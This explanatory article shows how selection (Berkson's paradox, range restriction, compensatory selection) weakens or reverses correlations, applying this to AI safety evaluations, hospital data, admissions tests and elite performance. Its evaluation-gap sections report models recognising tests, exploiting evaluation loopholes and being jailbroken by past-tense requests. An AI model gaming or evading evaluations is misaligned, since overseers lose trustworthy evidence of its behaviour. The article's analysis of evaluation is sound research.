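# How selection distorts early signals of AI capability and risk

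## Early indicators and the filters between measurement and outcome

An early indicator is a measurement used to predict an outcome before it is known. Hospitals use early indicators to find patients who may be developing a dangerous infection, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use them to judge whether a new model will behave safely after its public release. To find out whether an indicator works, analysts usually compare past measurements with what happened afterwards. Selection, which is any process that decides which cases, scores or outcomes enter the data, can distort this comparison and make a useful indicator look weak, worthless or even misleading. AI models go through several rounds of selection between their first test and the last incident report about them.

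### Basic terms

The outcome is what later happens in use, such as the rate at which a model misbehaves or an incident that causes harm. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together across a set of cases. When it is near 1, cases that are high on one measurement tend to be high on the other; when it is near −1, they tend to be low on the other; and when it is near 0, there is no steady tendency either way. When both measurements are yes or no, it is simpler to compare how often the outcome follows a warning with how often it occurs without one. Either result describes only the cases used to calculate it, and a different set of cases can give a different result.

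The base rate is how common the outcome is before anyone consults an indicator. If one model in 100 has a serious flaw, a test that catches every flawed model and wrongly flags only 5% of the sound ones will still raise about five false alarms for each true one. How often the relevant situations occur in real use matters in a similar way. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They calculate that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose in use once this frequency is included.

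Predictive validity is how well an indicator predicts an outcome across the whole population it is meant for. Any claim of predictive validity has to name that population, because an indicator can predict well in one and badly in another. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. When outside researchers checked the model, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

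### From training to incident report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of developing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Developers gather and clean training data, then run a very costly first stage of training that produces a base model. In post-training, they refine that model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. They then build the model into a product with added parts such as content filters, deploy it within the company or to customers, and keep collecting feedback and correcting faults. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the process by where the model is, from a closed computing environment during research to internal use and then use outside the company, with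 incident response and disclosure at the end.

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities or behaviour before release. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), these tests inform the company's decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it needs and what the next round of safety training should address. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

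Many developers also make if-then commitments, which set out in advance how they will respond to a given test result. According to Bengio and colleagues, Meta's framework permits release at moderate risk with suitable mitigations, forbids release at high risk, and stops development at critical risk. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Governments also want test results. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models.

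These decisions all assume that test results will hold in use. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), that inference requires enough test cases to tell a real difference from chance and inputs that resemble those the model will meet in use. A pass must also reflect some lasting property of the model, since a model can learn to pass the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) treats success at predicting behavior in use as a natural benchmark of how well developers understand their systems. But checking whether a prediction came true also requires a record that links test results to later outcomes for the same models, and the filters act on this record.

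### Where the record loses cases

Some of the loss occurs before any outside reader sees a score, because a developer has more models, and more versions of each, than it puts forward. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's findings and the later behavior of Mythos 5.2 therefore come from two somewhat different models.

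Evaluators also choose which tasks to set and which runs to count, and these choices can change the score substantially. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and concluded that a score from one format alone cannot be interpreted. A developer could make a model look safer, without falsifying any results, by reporting only the format in which it scores better.

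The next filter is the decision to release. A model that its developer withholds has a test score but no outcome in public use, a problem that statisticians call selective labels. If-then commitments turn this filter into policy. Under a rule like Meta's, the models with the most alarming results are never released, so there is no public record to show whether the alarm was right. Safeguards complicate the record of the models that are released. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, thezvi explains, and differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A count of incidents with Fable would therefore measure the model and its safeguards together. The same problem arises when schools act on predictions. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student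 data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. If an early-warning system flags a student and the help that follows prevents the student from failing, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

Developers alternate between post-training and testing, so the score they finally report often comes from a model they have already retrained in response to earlier scores. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes this as an advantage of in-house testing, because a company can find weaknesses during training and change its safety measures before deployment. This may well be an advantage, but it also means that most released models have passed, so a pass does little to distinguish them. A pass also does not show whether training removed a fault or only the sign of it that the test detects. Evaluation awareness, a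 model's recognition that it is being tested, adds to this doubt because it may change the model's behaviour.

The last filter is on outcomes, because a failure is recorded only if someone notices it, traces it to a model and reports it. Bengio and colleagues observe that many potential harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited even where misuse is well documented, as with scams and fraud. Companies also hold information back. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic states that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its remedy is to give METR's staff access like that of employees and to let METR publish the results of its risk assessments. Uneven attention can instead increase the number of recorded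 failures. Staff who know that a model triggered a warning may watch it more closely and log more of its failures, which would make the warning look more accurate than it was.

### The evaluation gap and two explanations of it

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Tests often overstate usefulness. In one study they cite, an AI agent produced working code that still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before it could be used in a real project. Tests may also miss dangerous capabilities before release, because it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

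The Report traces the gap to three limitations of testing. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure; multiple-choice questions, for instance, let a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Benchmark scores alone also predict behaviour in use poorly. Researchers who trained language models to sound warm found that the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Finally, testers cannot anticipate every way a model can fail; for example, a user can sometimes get past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

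Other reviews support the view that the test measures the wrong thing, or too little of the right one. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of their 210 benchmarks test only for known risks that the designers had defined beforehand, and that 79% rely mainly or solely on binary results such as pass or fail, which ignore how severe a failure is. Designers also use measures such as refusal rates as proxies for harm, though halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that real tasks often have vague goals and results that are hard to measure, and that most assessments examine a model in isolation, although in use it may interact with people and other AI systems.

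Filtered data can also explain why a test fails to predict outcomes, even when the test itself has no fault. If developers released every model they trained, without safeguards, and someone recorded every outcome, a poor test would still fail to predict those outcomes. If a test predicted them well in that full record but badly in the existing one, the filters would be the cause of the failure. The two problems need different remedies, because improving the test would not restore the missing cases, and a test of the wrong thing would still fail with a complete record.

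A weak correlation among released models fits both explanations, so it matters how each piece of evidence was produced. The study of warm-sounding models is fairly clear evidence against the tests, because the researchers made the versions themselves and compared scores and errors directly, with no release decision in between. Another study that Bengio and colleagues cite is harder to interpret. It found that models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. This shows that a high score doesn't guarantee safe, clear responses, but the study can't show whether models with low scores would have done worse, because it covers only high scorers.

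### Weaker, hidden and reversed relations

A filter can weaken the relation between a warning and an outcome, so that models with the warning still have worse outcomes than models without it, but the difference shrinks. One common cause is range restriction, where the filter leaves only a narrow span of scores to compare. A filter can also hide the relation, either because the two groups appear to have similar outcomes or because one of them has no recorded outcomes. And it can reverse the relation, so that models with a warning appear safer than models without one. A reversal can arise when release depends on both the indicator and something else related to the outcome. Release is then a collider, a variable that two others influence.

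To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose developers have trained 200 models and a safety test flags 100 of them. If all 200 were deployed, 40 of the flagged models and 10 of the others would cause serious harm, a base rate of 25%. Harm is four times as common among flagged models (40%) as among the others (10%), so the test is good by that standard.

Suppose the developers release all 100 models that had no warning and send the 100 that had one to a second, more thorough review. After that review, they release 60 and hold back 40. The public record then depends on how many of the 40 would have caused harm.

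| Would-be harmful models among the 40 held back | Harmful models among the 60 released with a warning | Rate of harm after a warning | Rate of harm without a warning | Relation in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (reviewers choose at random) | 24 | 40% | 10% | unchanged |
| 28 | 12 | 20% | 10% | weaker |
| 34 | 6 | 10% | 10% | hidden |
| 37 | 3 | 5% | 10% | reversed |

The models and the test are the same in every row. The reviewers' skill distorts the comparison, whereas holding models back at random does not. The better the reviewers are at finding harmful models, the worse the test looks to anyone who sees only the released models. In the last row, a released model with a warning is half as likely to cause harm as one without, and an analyst might reasonably advise the developers to drop the test. If they did, the 100 models it flagged would not be reviewed, and 40 of them would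 cause harm instead of 3.

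## How selection weakens or reverses a correlation

### Berkson's hospital patients

Joseph Berkson's *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946) showed that hospital admissions can create a correlation between two unrelated diseases. Some doctors at the time thought gall-bladder disease and diabetes were connected, and surgeons were removing gall bladders to treat diabetes. Berkson imagined a population in which the two diseases were unrelated and worked out what a doctor would see among hospital patients alone.

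Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions* gives a simplified version with a million people, of whom 1% have diabetes and 3% have gall-bladder disease. Neither disease affects the chance of having the other. Each disease gives a person a 5% chance of entering the hospital, so someone with both has a 9.75% chance. People with neither disease have a 1% chance.

| Condition | People in the population | Chance of admission | People in the hospital |
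|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 300 | 9.75% | 29 |
| Diabetes only | 9,700 | 5% | 485 |
| Gall-bladder disease only | 29,700 | 5% | 1,485 |
| Neither | 960,300 | 1% | 9,603 |

In the population, 3% of people with diabetes have gall-bladder disease, and so do 3% of everyone else. Among hospital patients, the figures are 5.7% and 13.4%, so a doctor who studied only patients might conclude that diabetes protects against gall-bladder disease. The gap arises because gall-bladder disease makes admission five times as likely for someone without diabetes (5% instead of 1%) but only about twice as likely for someone with diabetes (9.75% instead of 5%).

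The false link can also be negative. Berkson's comparison group was patients with refractive errors (faulty focusing of the eye), as Kraus explained in *The Use of Hospital Data* (1954). If only 1% of people with refractive errors were hospitalized for them, and Downey's other figures stayed the same, 15.5% of the eye patients would have gall-bladder disease, and the 5.7% among diabetics would look low. If 20% were hospitalized for them, 3.6% of the eye patients would have gall-bladder disease, and the same 5.7% would look high.

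Berkson's example was hypothetical, and decades passed before anyone demonstrated the effect in real data. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, used household interviews with 2,784 people, 257 of whom had been in hospital in the previous six months. He measured association with the odds ratio, which is the odds of a disease among people with some condition divided by the odds among people without it. A value of 1 means no association. For respiratory disease and diseases of the bones and organs of movement, the odds ratio was 1.06 in the whole sample and 4.06 among those who had been in hospital. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the association reversed, with an odds ratio of 1.89 in the whole sample and 0.37 among the hospitalised. But only one hospitalised person had both conditions. With two, the odds ratio would have been 0.77, so the size of the reversal is very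 uncertain.

Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* describes a clearer case, a study of malaria and salmonella infection in children. When researchers compared children who had salmonella with uninfected children, the odds ratio for malaria was 0.4, which made malaria look protective. When they instead compared the children who had salmonella with children who had other bacterial infections, the odds ratio was 1.9, which made malaria look like a risk factor.

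### What makes a variable a collider

A diagram of the hospital example has one arrow from gall-bladder disease to admission, another from diabetes to admission, and none between the diseases. Admission is called a collider because two arrows meet there. The two diseases are uncorrelated in the population as a whole. They are correlated among hospital patients, because a patient without diabetes must have been admitted for another reason, which makes gall-bladder disease more likely.

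Selection creates a false link between two traits only if both affect who is selected. Kraus illustrated this with smoking and lung cancer, at a time when the evidence connecting them came largely from hospitals. He supposed a population in which the two were unrelated and 60% of people smoked. If half of the people with lung cancer and 0.5% of everyone else were in hospital, whether or not they smoked, then 60% of hospital patients would be smokers both among those with lung cancer and among those without it, so the hospital data would show no link. He argued that smoking does not by itself send anyone to hospital, so hospital admission could not have created the link with lung cancer seen in hospital records.

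Studying only hospital patients could, however, have hidden a real link between smoking and lung cancer. In Kraus's second hypothetical population, 80% of people with lung cancer smoked, compared with 60% of everyone else. He then assumed that smoking also caused some of the diseases in the comparison group, so that 1.4% of smokers without lung cancer were in hospital, compared with 0.5% of non-smokers without it. Among hospital patients, 80% of those with lung cancer smoked, as did 80.8% of the comparison group.

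Studying only cases that share a later consequence of a collider has a similar effect. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* calls such a consequence a "child" of the collider. For example, a researcher who studies only AI models with public incident records has selected on release, even if the data don't include release as a variable. The article also notes that collider bias may explain why obesity often appears to be linked to lower mortality among people with chronic diseases.

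Adding the outcome to the diagram shows how selection affects an early indicator. Let X be the indicator, Y the outcome, and S the score or judgement that decides which cases are selected. Let Z be a second merit, meaning another quality that helps a case get selected and also improves its outcome. X and Z both have arrows to S, and Z has an arrow to Y. Among the selected cases, a low X tends to go with a high Z, because a case low on both would not have been selected. In this pattern, called compensatory selection, Z improves the outcomes of the cases with low X, so X looks less useful than it is.

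### The effect of a cut-off

The size of the effect is easiest to work out when X, Y and S are jointly normal, meaning that each variable and any weighted sum of them follows a bell curve, and that the relations between them are straight lines with random scatter. Here all three are also standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore 1, and the covariance of any two, which measures how far they move together, equals their correlation. The correlation of X with Y in the whole population is written r(XY), and likewise for the other pairs.

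Now keep only the cases in which S exceeds a cut-off a. Let h be the height of the normal curve at a, divided by the share of cases kept, and let k = h(h − a). Among the kept cases:

- the covariance of X and Y is r(XY) − k·r(XS)·r(YS)
- the variance of X is 1 − k·r(XS)²
- the variance of Y is 1 − k·r(YS)²

The new correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances.

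These formulas follow from how the cut-off changes S. Among the kept cases, S has a mean of h and a variance of 1 − k, so k is the share of its variance that selection removes. This share is 0 when every case is kept and approaches 1 as the cut-off rises. X is the sum of r(XS)·S and a remainder independent of S, and Y is likewise the sum of r(YS)·S and a remainder independent of S. The cut-off doesn't change the remainders, but it reduces the variance of S. The contribution of S to the covariance of X and Y therefore shrinks from r(XS)·r(YS) to (1 − k)·r(XS)·r(YS), and the covariance falls by k·r(XS)·r(YS).

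When selectors use X alone, S is the same as X, so r(XS) is 1 and r(YS) equals r(XY). The covariance becomes (1 − k)·r(XY), which keeps its sign because k is always less than 1. The correlation shrinks to r(XY) times the square root of (1 − k)/(1 − k·r(XY)²). If selectors keep the top 10% on X, for which k is about 0.83, a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.23 and one of 0.20 falls to 0.08. This is the simplest case of range restriction. Selection on Y alone shrinks the correlation by the same amount, but it also makes the slope, the average gain in Y per point of X, look smaller, whereas selection on X leaves the slope unchanged.

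*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* describes how selection weakened the correlation between scores on an admission test for German medical schools and students' later success. Hamburg admitted almost 30% of its applicants in 2011. But applicants knew about the test in advance, and those who doubted their chances either didn't apply or didn't prepare, so selection began before anyone took it. According to the article, the admitted students were all strong in the natural sciences, so differences in this ability could no longer explain who did well.

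Selection reverses the correlation when it pushes the covariance below zero, which happens when k·r(XS)·r(YS) is larger than r(XY). Selection on X or Y alone can never do this, so the selection variable has to depend on something else that matters for the outcome.

### A useful indicator and a useless one

Suppose X correlates 0.2 with the outcome, an independent second merit Z correlates 0.6 with it, and selectors keep the top 10% by X + Z. The cut-off a is 1.282 standard deviations above the average, and the normal curve's height there is 0.1755. Dividing that height by 0.10 gives h = 1.755, so k is 1.755 × (1.755 − 1.282), or about 0.83.

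X and Z count equally in the sum, so r(XS) is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The outcome's correlation with the sum, r(YS), is (0.2 + 0.6)/√2, or about 0.57. The product of these two correlations is 0.40. Selection lowers the covariance of X and Y by k times that product, or 0.33, which takes it from 0.20 to about −0.13 among the kept cases. The variance of X falls to 0.58 and that of Y to 0.73, so the correlation becomes −0.13/√(0.58 × 0.73), or about −0.20.

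An indicator with a correlation of +0.20 among all candidates thus has a correlation of −0.20 among those selected. The correlation reverses because X and Z, which are independent among all candidates, have a correlation of −0.71 among those selected.

Now suppose X has no correlation with the outcome Y, and Z has a correlation of 0.5 with it. Selection lowers the covariance of X and Y from 0 by 0.83 × 0.25, to about −0.21. The variance of X is again 0.58 and the variance of Y is 0.90, so the correlation between X and Y among the selected is about −0.29.

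| Share kept | k | Useful indicator (X 0.2, Z 0.6) | Useless indicator (X 0, Z 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.19 | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| 50% | 0.64 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| 10% | 0.83 | −0.20 | −0.29 |
| 1% | 0.90 | −0.26 | −0.32 |

The useful indicator loses its whole correlation once selectors reject about 29% of the cases, so the selection need not be especially strict.

### How much weight the selectors give the indicator

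X's correlation with the outcome reverses in this example because the selectors give X too much weight. Z is three times as good a predictor as X, but the sum X + Z weights them equally. If the selectors gave Z three times the weight of X and again kept the top 10%, the correlation between X and the outcome among the selected would be slightly positive (+0.04), though too small to notice in most samples.

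This holds generally in the normal model. When S is the best possible prediction of Y from X and the other evidence, r(XS)·r(YS) equals r(XY). The covariance after selection is then (1 − k)·r(XY), which stays positive however strict the cut-off. Selectors who weigh their evidence correctly can therefore make a good indicator look less useful, but selectors reverse its correlation only if they overrate it. The relation in the earlier illustration with 200 AI models reversed for a similar reason, because the first test alone decided whether each model without a warning was released.

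Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, similarly found by simulation that range restriction and badly weighted admissions criteria could each produce correlations that were misleadingly low or even negative. Critics of the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study, had pointed to successful astronomers with low scores. Small simulated students with two independent strengths, a test score and something like research experience. Each explained a quarter of the variation in later performance, and chance explained the other half. He tried several admission rules, admitting 23% of the students, roughly the ratio of first-year physics doctoral students to physics graduates in the United States.

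Small built diminishing returns into his model, so that more of one strength helps less when the other is lacking. In a simpler linear version, with the two strengths correctly weighted, the correlation between test scores and performance falls from 0.50 among all students to about 0.19 among those admitted. Small also split the admitted students into two tiers, because students in a single department are mostly of similar standing. Within the lower tier, the correlation in the linear version is only about 0.02.

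### Huber, Cohen and Staub

Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022), in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, asked how selection would affect a test that was in fact useless. In their opening example, height had no significant correlation with points scored or with Win Shares, a measure of a player's overall contribution, among 540 players in the 2018 season of the National Basketball Association (NBA), either overall or among players in the same position. Height clearly helps in basketball, but a short player has to be exceptional at almost everything else to reach the NBA. The players ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches, so a lack of variation in height cannot explain the result. In a sample of this size, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.08 to be statistically significant, so the data are also consistent with a small advantage for tall players.

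For their main study, Huber and colleagues simulated 10 million applicants to a degree programme. Each applicant had four hidden traits that mattered equally for finishing the degree. The researchers converted each trait into a probability that the applicant had enough of it, then multiplied the four probabilities to get the chance of finishing. The simulated admissions committee saw only four imperfect measures: a test, grades, reference letters and a personal statement. It added these up and accepted the top 10%. The researchers compared this rule with accepting everyone and with ignoring the test, in four situations that differed in what the test measured and how the committee used it.

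| The test in the simulation | Test scores and completion among the accepted | Completion rate when the committee uses the test | Completion rate when it ignores the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | strongly negative | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| Valid, unrelated to the other measures | positive but weaker | 60.0% | 55.1% |
| Valid, but given 30% too much weight | close to zero (0.09) | 60.0% | 55.1% |
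| Valid, overlapping with grades | zero (0.003) | 62.8% | 60.8% |

If everyone were admitted, 33.4% would finish. The correlations appear to be between test percentile and the average completion rate at that percentile, which makes them much larger than correlations across individual students would be. Only their signs matter here.

In the last two rows, the committee gives the test too much weight, openly in the third situation and unintentionally in the fourth. In the fourth, grades partly reflect the same trait as the test, so the sum counts that trait about 1.4 times as heavily as two of the others. In both situations the test has almost no correlation with completion among accepted students, but a committee that dropped it would admit more students who fail to finish.

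Huber and colleagues also varied how selective the committee was. With a useless test, rejecting just 5% of applicants was enough to produce a negative correlation between scores and completion among accepted students. They argue that finding no correlation among accepted students is therefore evidence that the test is valid, since a useless test that helped decide admissions should show a negative one. They also argue that several studies of the GRE that found no relation with completion should have reached the opposite conclusion.

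### When a missing correlation is evidence

In the normal model, the claim follows from the covariance formula. If X and Y are uncorrelated among the kept cases, then r(XY) must equal k·r(XS)·r(YS), which is positive as long as the selectors favoured high values of X and chose cases that did better on average. The more selective they were, the higher the population correlation that a zero implies. Suppose again that selectors add X to a second merit that correlates 0.6 with the outcome. A zero correlation between X and the outcome among the top 10% would imply a correlation of about 0.43 in the whole population. If the selectors rejected only 5%, a zero among the kept cases would imply about 0.06.

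The argument holds only if the selectors used the test and let strength elsewhere make up for a low score. If they ignored it, a useless test would not correlate with success before or after selection. Huber and colleagues found the same result when the committee applied a minimum score but never saw the scores themselves. The other grounds for selection must also predict success, since otherwise a low scorer's other strengths would not improve the outcome.

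All the cases must also have passed through much the same filter and met similar conditions afterwards. Huber and colleagues warn that the best-funded universities tend to admit students with higher scores and give them more support, which helps them finish. A study that pools universities could then find a zero or positive correlation for a useless test. The same could happen within one university if staff gave high scorers more help.

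The estimate also has to be precise, and real samples are much smaller than the ten million simulated applicants. In the table for the normal model, a useless indicator has a correlation of only −0.05 when selectors reject 5%. A study would need about 3,000 cases to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from zero. When a small study finds no significant correlation, the true correlation among the selected may well be negative, so the finding is weak evidence about the indicator's validity.

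A negative correlation is even harder to interpret. In the worked example, a useful indicator had a correlation of −0.20 with the outcome among the top 10%. A useless indicator would have the same correlation if the second merit correlated 0.35 with the outcome instead of 0.6. Without independent knowledge of the second merit, we could not tell these cases apart, however much data we had on the indicator and outcome among those selected. Huber and colleagues accept that a valid test can show a positive, negative or zero correlation after selection.

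Their argument is therefore a good reason not to dismiss a test because it shows no correlation among the selected. The lack of correlation supports the test's validity only if the sample is large and someone has documented how the selectors used the test. Both conditions are hard to meet for AI models. Among 30 released models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.36 in either direction to be statistically significant.

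### Where the normal model fails

Real scores often have a ceiling, which can make the correlation among top scorers lower than the normal model predicts. Downey examined about 1,400 young Americans who had taken the SAT, a college entrance exam with verbal and mathematics sections. Their scores on the two sections had a correlation of 0.73. Among those with a total of at least 1000, the correlation was 0.39, close to the model's prediction of 0.41. Among the 95 people with at least 1320, it was −0.34, although the model predicts a value close to zero. The model is inaccurate for this group because neither section score can exceed 800, so the best students' totals vary less than they would under a normal curve. Calculating k from the actual spread of their totals gives a prediction of −0.31.

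A nonlinear relation causes a different kind of error. In simulations by Huber and colleagues, completion rose steeply with test scores among the weakest applicants and more slowly after that. When the committee overweighted the test, the slope among accepted students barely changed until the acceptance rate fell to about 25%. Below that rate, almost no low scorers got in, so the steep part of the relation disappeared from the data and the slope dropped quickly to zero. The normal model would have predicted a steadier decline.

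The effect also depends on the selection rule, which may not be a single cut-off. When Downey kept only students with totals from 1200 up to 1300, as if better students had gone elsewhere, the correlation between the two sections was −0.84. Because the totals varied so little, students who scored higher on one section generally scored lower on the other. In *Berkson Goes to College*, Downey instead admitted anyone with at least 720 on either section, and the correlation was −0.38. By contrast, if X and Z are independent and a case must meet a separate minimum on each, they remain independent among the cases that pass, because a high Z cannot make up for a low X. A developer that requires a model to pass each safety test separately would therefore distort its record less than one that forms an overall judgement.

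Many outcomes are yes or no, and serious harms are rare, so odds ratios are easier to work with than correlations. Selection multiplies the odds ratio between two conditions by a factor. This factor is the chance of selection for cases with both conditions times the chance for cases with neither, divided by the product of the chances for cases with only the first and cases with only the second. In Downey's hospital this is 0.0975 × 0.01 divided by 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.39, so two unrelated diseases appear to have an odds ratio of 0.39. If people with both diseases had a 25% chance of admission, the factor would be 1 and the hospital data would give the correct odds ratio.

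The same calculation explains the reversal among the 200 AI models. Before review, the odds ratio between a warning and harm was 6. The reviewers released 7.5% of the harmful models with warnings, 95% of the harmless models with warnings, and every model without a warning. This selection multiplied the odds ratio by 0.075/0.95, or about 0.08, reducing it from 6 to 0.47.

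## A disputed case: early and adult performance among the world's best

Critics say that Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) mistook an effect of selection for a fact about how people become great. Their review, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, combined 19 datasets on 34,839 adults who had reached the top in sport, science, chess, music and other fields. It concluded that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people, and that, among adults at the highest levels, those who went furthest had tended to do worse than their rivals when young. Three comparisons support the second claim.

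| Field | Higher group | Lower group | The higher group's early record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 508 world-class athletes | 420 national-class athletes | weaker championship results in the early years |
| Science | 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry | 1,595 nominees who did not win | lower citation ranking early on |
| Chess | 15 players who ranked in the world's top 3 | 9 players who ranked 4th to 10th | 62 Elo points lower at age 14 |

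Chess players are rated in Elo points. At their peak, the top-3 players were rated 48 points above the other group, enough to expect them to score about 57% in games between the two groups. At age 14, they were rated far enough below the other group to expect them to score only 41%.

World-class athletes had also practised their main sport less, and other sports more, than national-class athletes, while the better junior performers had specialised more. Güllich (2021) had already described this contrast in sport, and found that games that children organised themselves made almost no difference at either age. Güllich and colleagues suggest that a child who tries several disciplines may find one that suits them better, become a more adaptable learner and run less risk of injury or burnout. They advise elite programmes not to select children for top early performance.

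### Why most champions were not early stars

According to Güllich and colleagues, 82% of athletes who compete internationally as juniors never do so as adults, and 72% of those who compete internationally as adults did not do so as juniors. They combine the two figures to calculate the share of athletes in either group who belonged to both. If P is the share of international juniors who also compete internationally as adults (0.18) and R is the share of international adults who also did so as juniors (0.28), the overlap is 1/(1/P + 1/R − 1), or about 12%. Nearly 90% of the athletes therefore belonged to only one group.

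This measure makes groups look very different even when they share many members. Two top-ten lists with five names in common are 67% different by this measure. Groups of unequal size also can never overlap completely. The review reports that children in the top 1% on cognitive tests and adults in the top 5% of earners are 99% different people, but the figure would be 80% even if every one of those children had become a top earner.

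The figure is also weak evidence of whether early success is a good sign, because early stars are so rare. Suppose there are 1,000 international juniors and 105,000 other young athletes. If 180 of the juniors and 463 of the others compete internationally as adults, the shares match those in the review: 18% of the juniors succeed, and 72% of the successful adults come from the other group. But only 0.44% of the other group succeed, so an international junior is about 41 times as likely to succeed. The odds ratio is about 49, the same as Güllich and colleagues found across seven samples with 1.8 million athletes. They accept that early stars have much better prospects than everyone else, and explain that most champions come from the other group because it is so much larger.

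Even a strong correlation would produce this much turnover. In the normal model, the invented figures above correspond to a correlation of about 0.67 between early and adult performance among all athletes. *Why the tails come apart* describes the same pattern in tennis. Elite players serve very fast, but the players with the fastest serves on record were not the very best players of their time.

### The collider objection

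The negative relation among top adults needs a different explanation, and several critics proposed Berkson's paradox. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top* suggested that the researchers may have conditioned on a collider, and mentioned the success of short players in the NBA. Alex Dimakis made a similar criticism in a post on X, which the commenter MontyCarloHall brought into an online discussion of the review.

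Michel Nivard illustrated the objection with a simulation in which entry to the elite depended on both early and adult performance. Early and adult performance were positively related in the whole simulated population but negatively related among the elite, which Nivard called "the mechanical consequence of selection". Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias* quotes his result.

The normal model shows how much weight early performance would need for this to happen. Suppose again that the correlation between early and adult performance is 0.67 in the whole population, and that the elite are the top 0.6% on a weighted sum of the two.

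| Weight of early performance, if adult performance has a weight of 1 | Correlation among the elite |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.26 |
| 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | −0.31 |
| 1 | −0.39 |

A fairly small weight on early performance is enough to reverse the correlation, but with no weight on it, the correlation shrinks and stays positive. This is the main difficulty for the critics, because Güllich and colleagues defined the groups in their three comparisons by adult achievement.

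Another participant in the online discussion made this point to MontyCarloHall, who replied that the review seemed to have pooled people who were elite as children, as adults or both. But everyone in the comparisons had qualified through their adult performance, and the researchers analysed junior athletes separately. Readers of The Common Reader, a literary blog, discussed the same issue. One called the review a textbook case of collider bias, but agreed that starting from elite adults and looking back at their youth would avoid the problem.

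Güllich and colleagues defend their result on similar grounds. They argue that a negative relation would not result from range restriction or from regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an extreme score to score less extremely when measured again. This is correct in the simple normal model, but it doesn't rule out a filter that acted on early performance before anyone reached the adult elite.

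### What else could reverse the relation

Early achievement may have helped some people into the samples even though the researchers never selected on it. This seems most plausible for the Nobel nominees. A nomination is a judgement about a scientist's standing, so someone who became famous young may be nominated for later work that would not have earned a nomination alone. If so, the nominees who never won would include many with excellent early records, and the laureates would seem to have started slowly by comparison. Sports data could have the same problem if researchers found their national-class athletes through squads that had admitted them on junior results.

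Talent programmes could also filter athletes earlier. Suppose clubs keep only teenagers who win early or show some other promise, and everyone else gives up the sport. If the clubs are strict enough and overrate early results, compensatory selection can leave a negative relation between early and adult performance among top adults, even when researchers later choose them on adult results alone.

A reversal could arise without any early filter if there are several routes to the top. Suppose the adult performance of a million fast starters averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and that of a million slow starters averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. About 159,000 fast starters and 91,000 slow starters would pass level 2, but only about 230 fast starters would pass level 4.5, compared with 1,350 slow starters. The fast starters are better on average, but the slow starters outnumber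 them at the extreme because their results vary more. A reader of The Common Reader suggested something similar, that people who were not prodigies might end up in many different niches and a lucky few would land in very productive ones.

The chess result could plausibly be due to chance, because it rests on only 24 players. Güllich and colleagues measured early progress by the age at which players became grandmasters, and found that the top-3 players' progress had been more gradual by 0.56 standard deviations. With groups of 15 and 9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.4, so the true difference could easily be zero. The "slower" players were also not slow by ordinary standards. The review names the former world champion Viswanathan Anand as less remarkable in his youth, but another of the blog's readers pointed out that he was champion of India at 16 and a grandmaster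 at 18.

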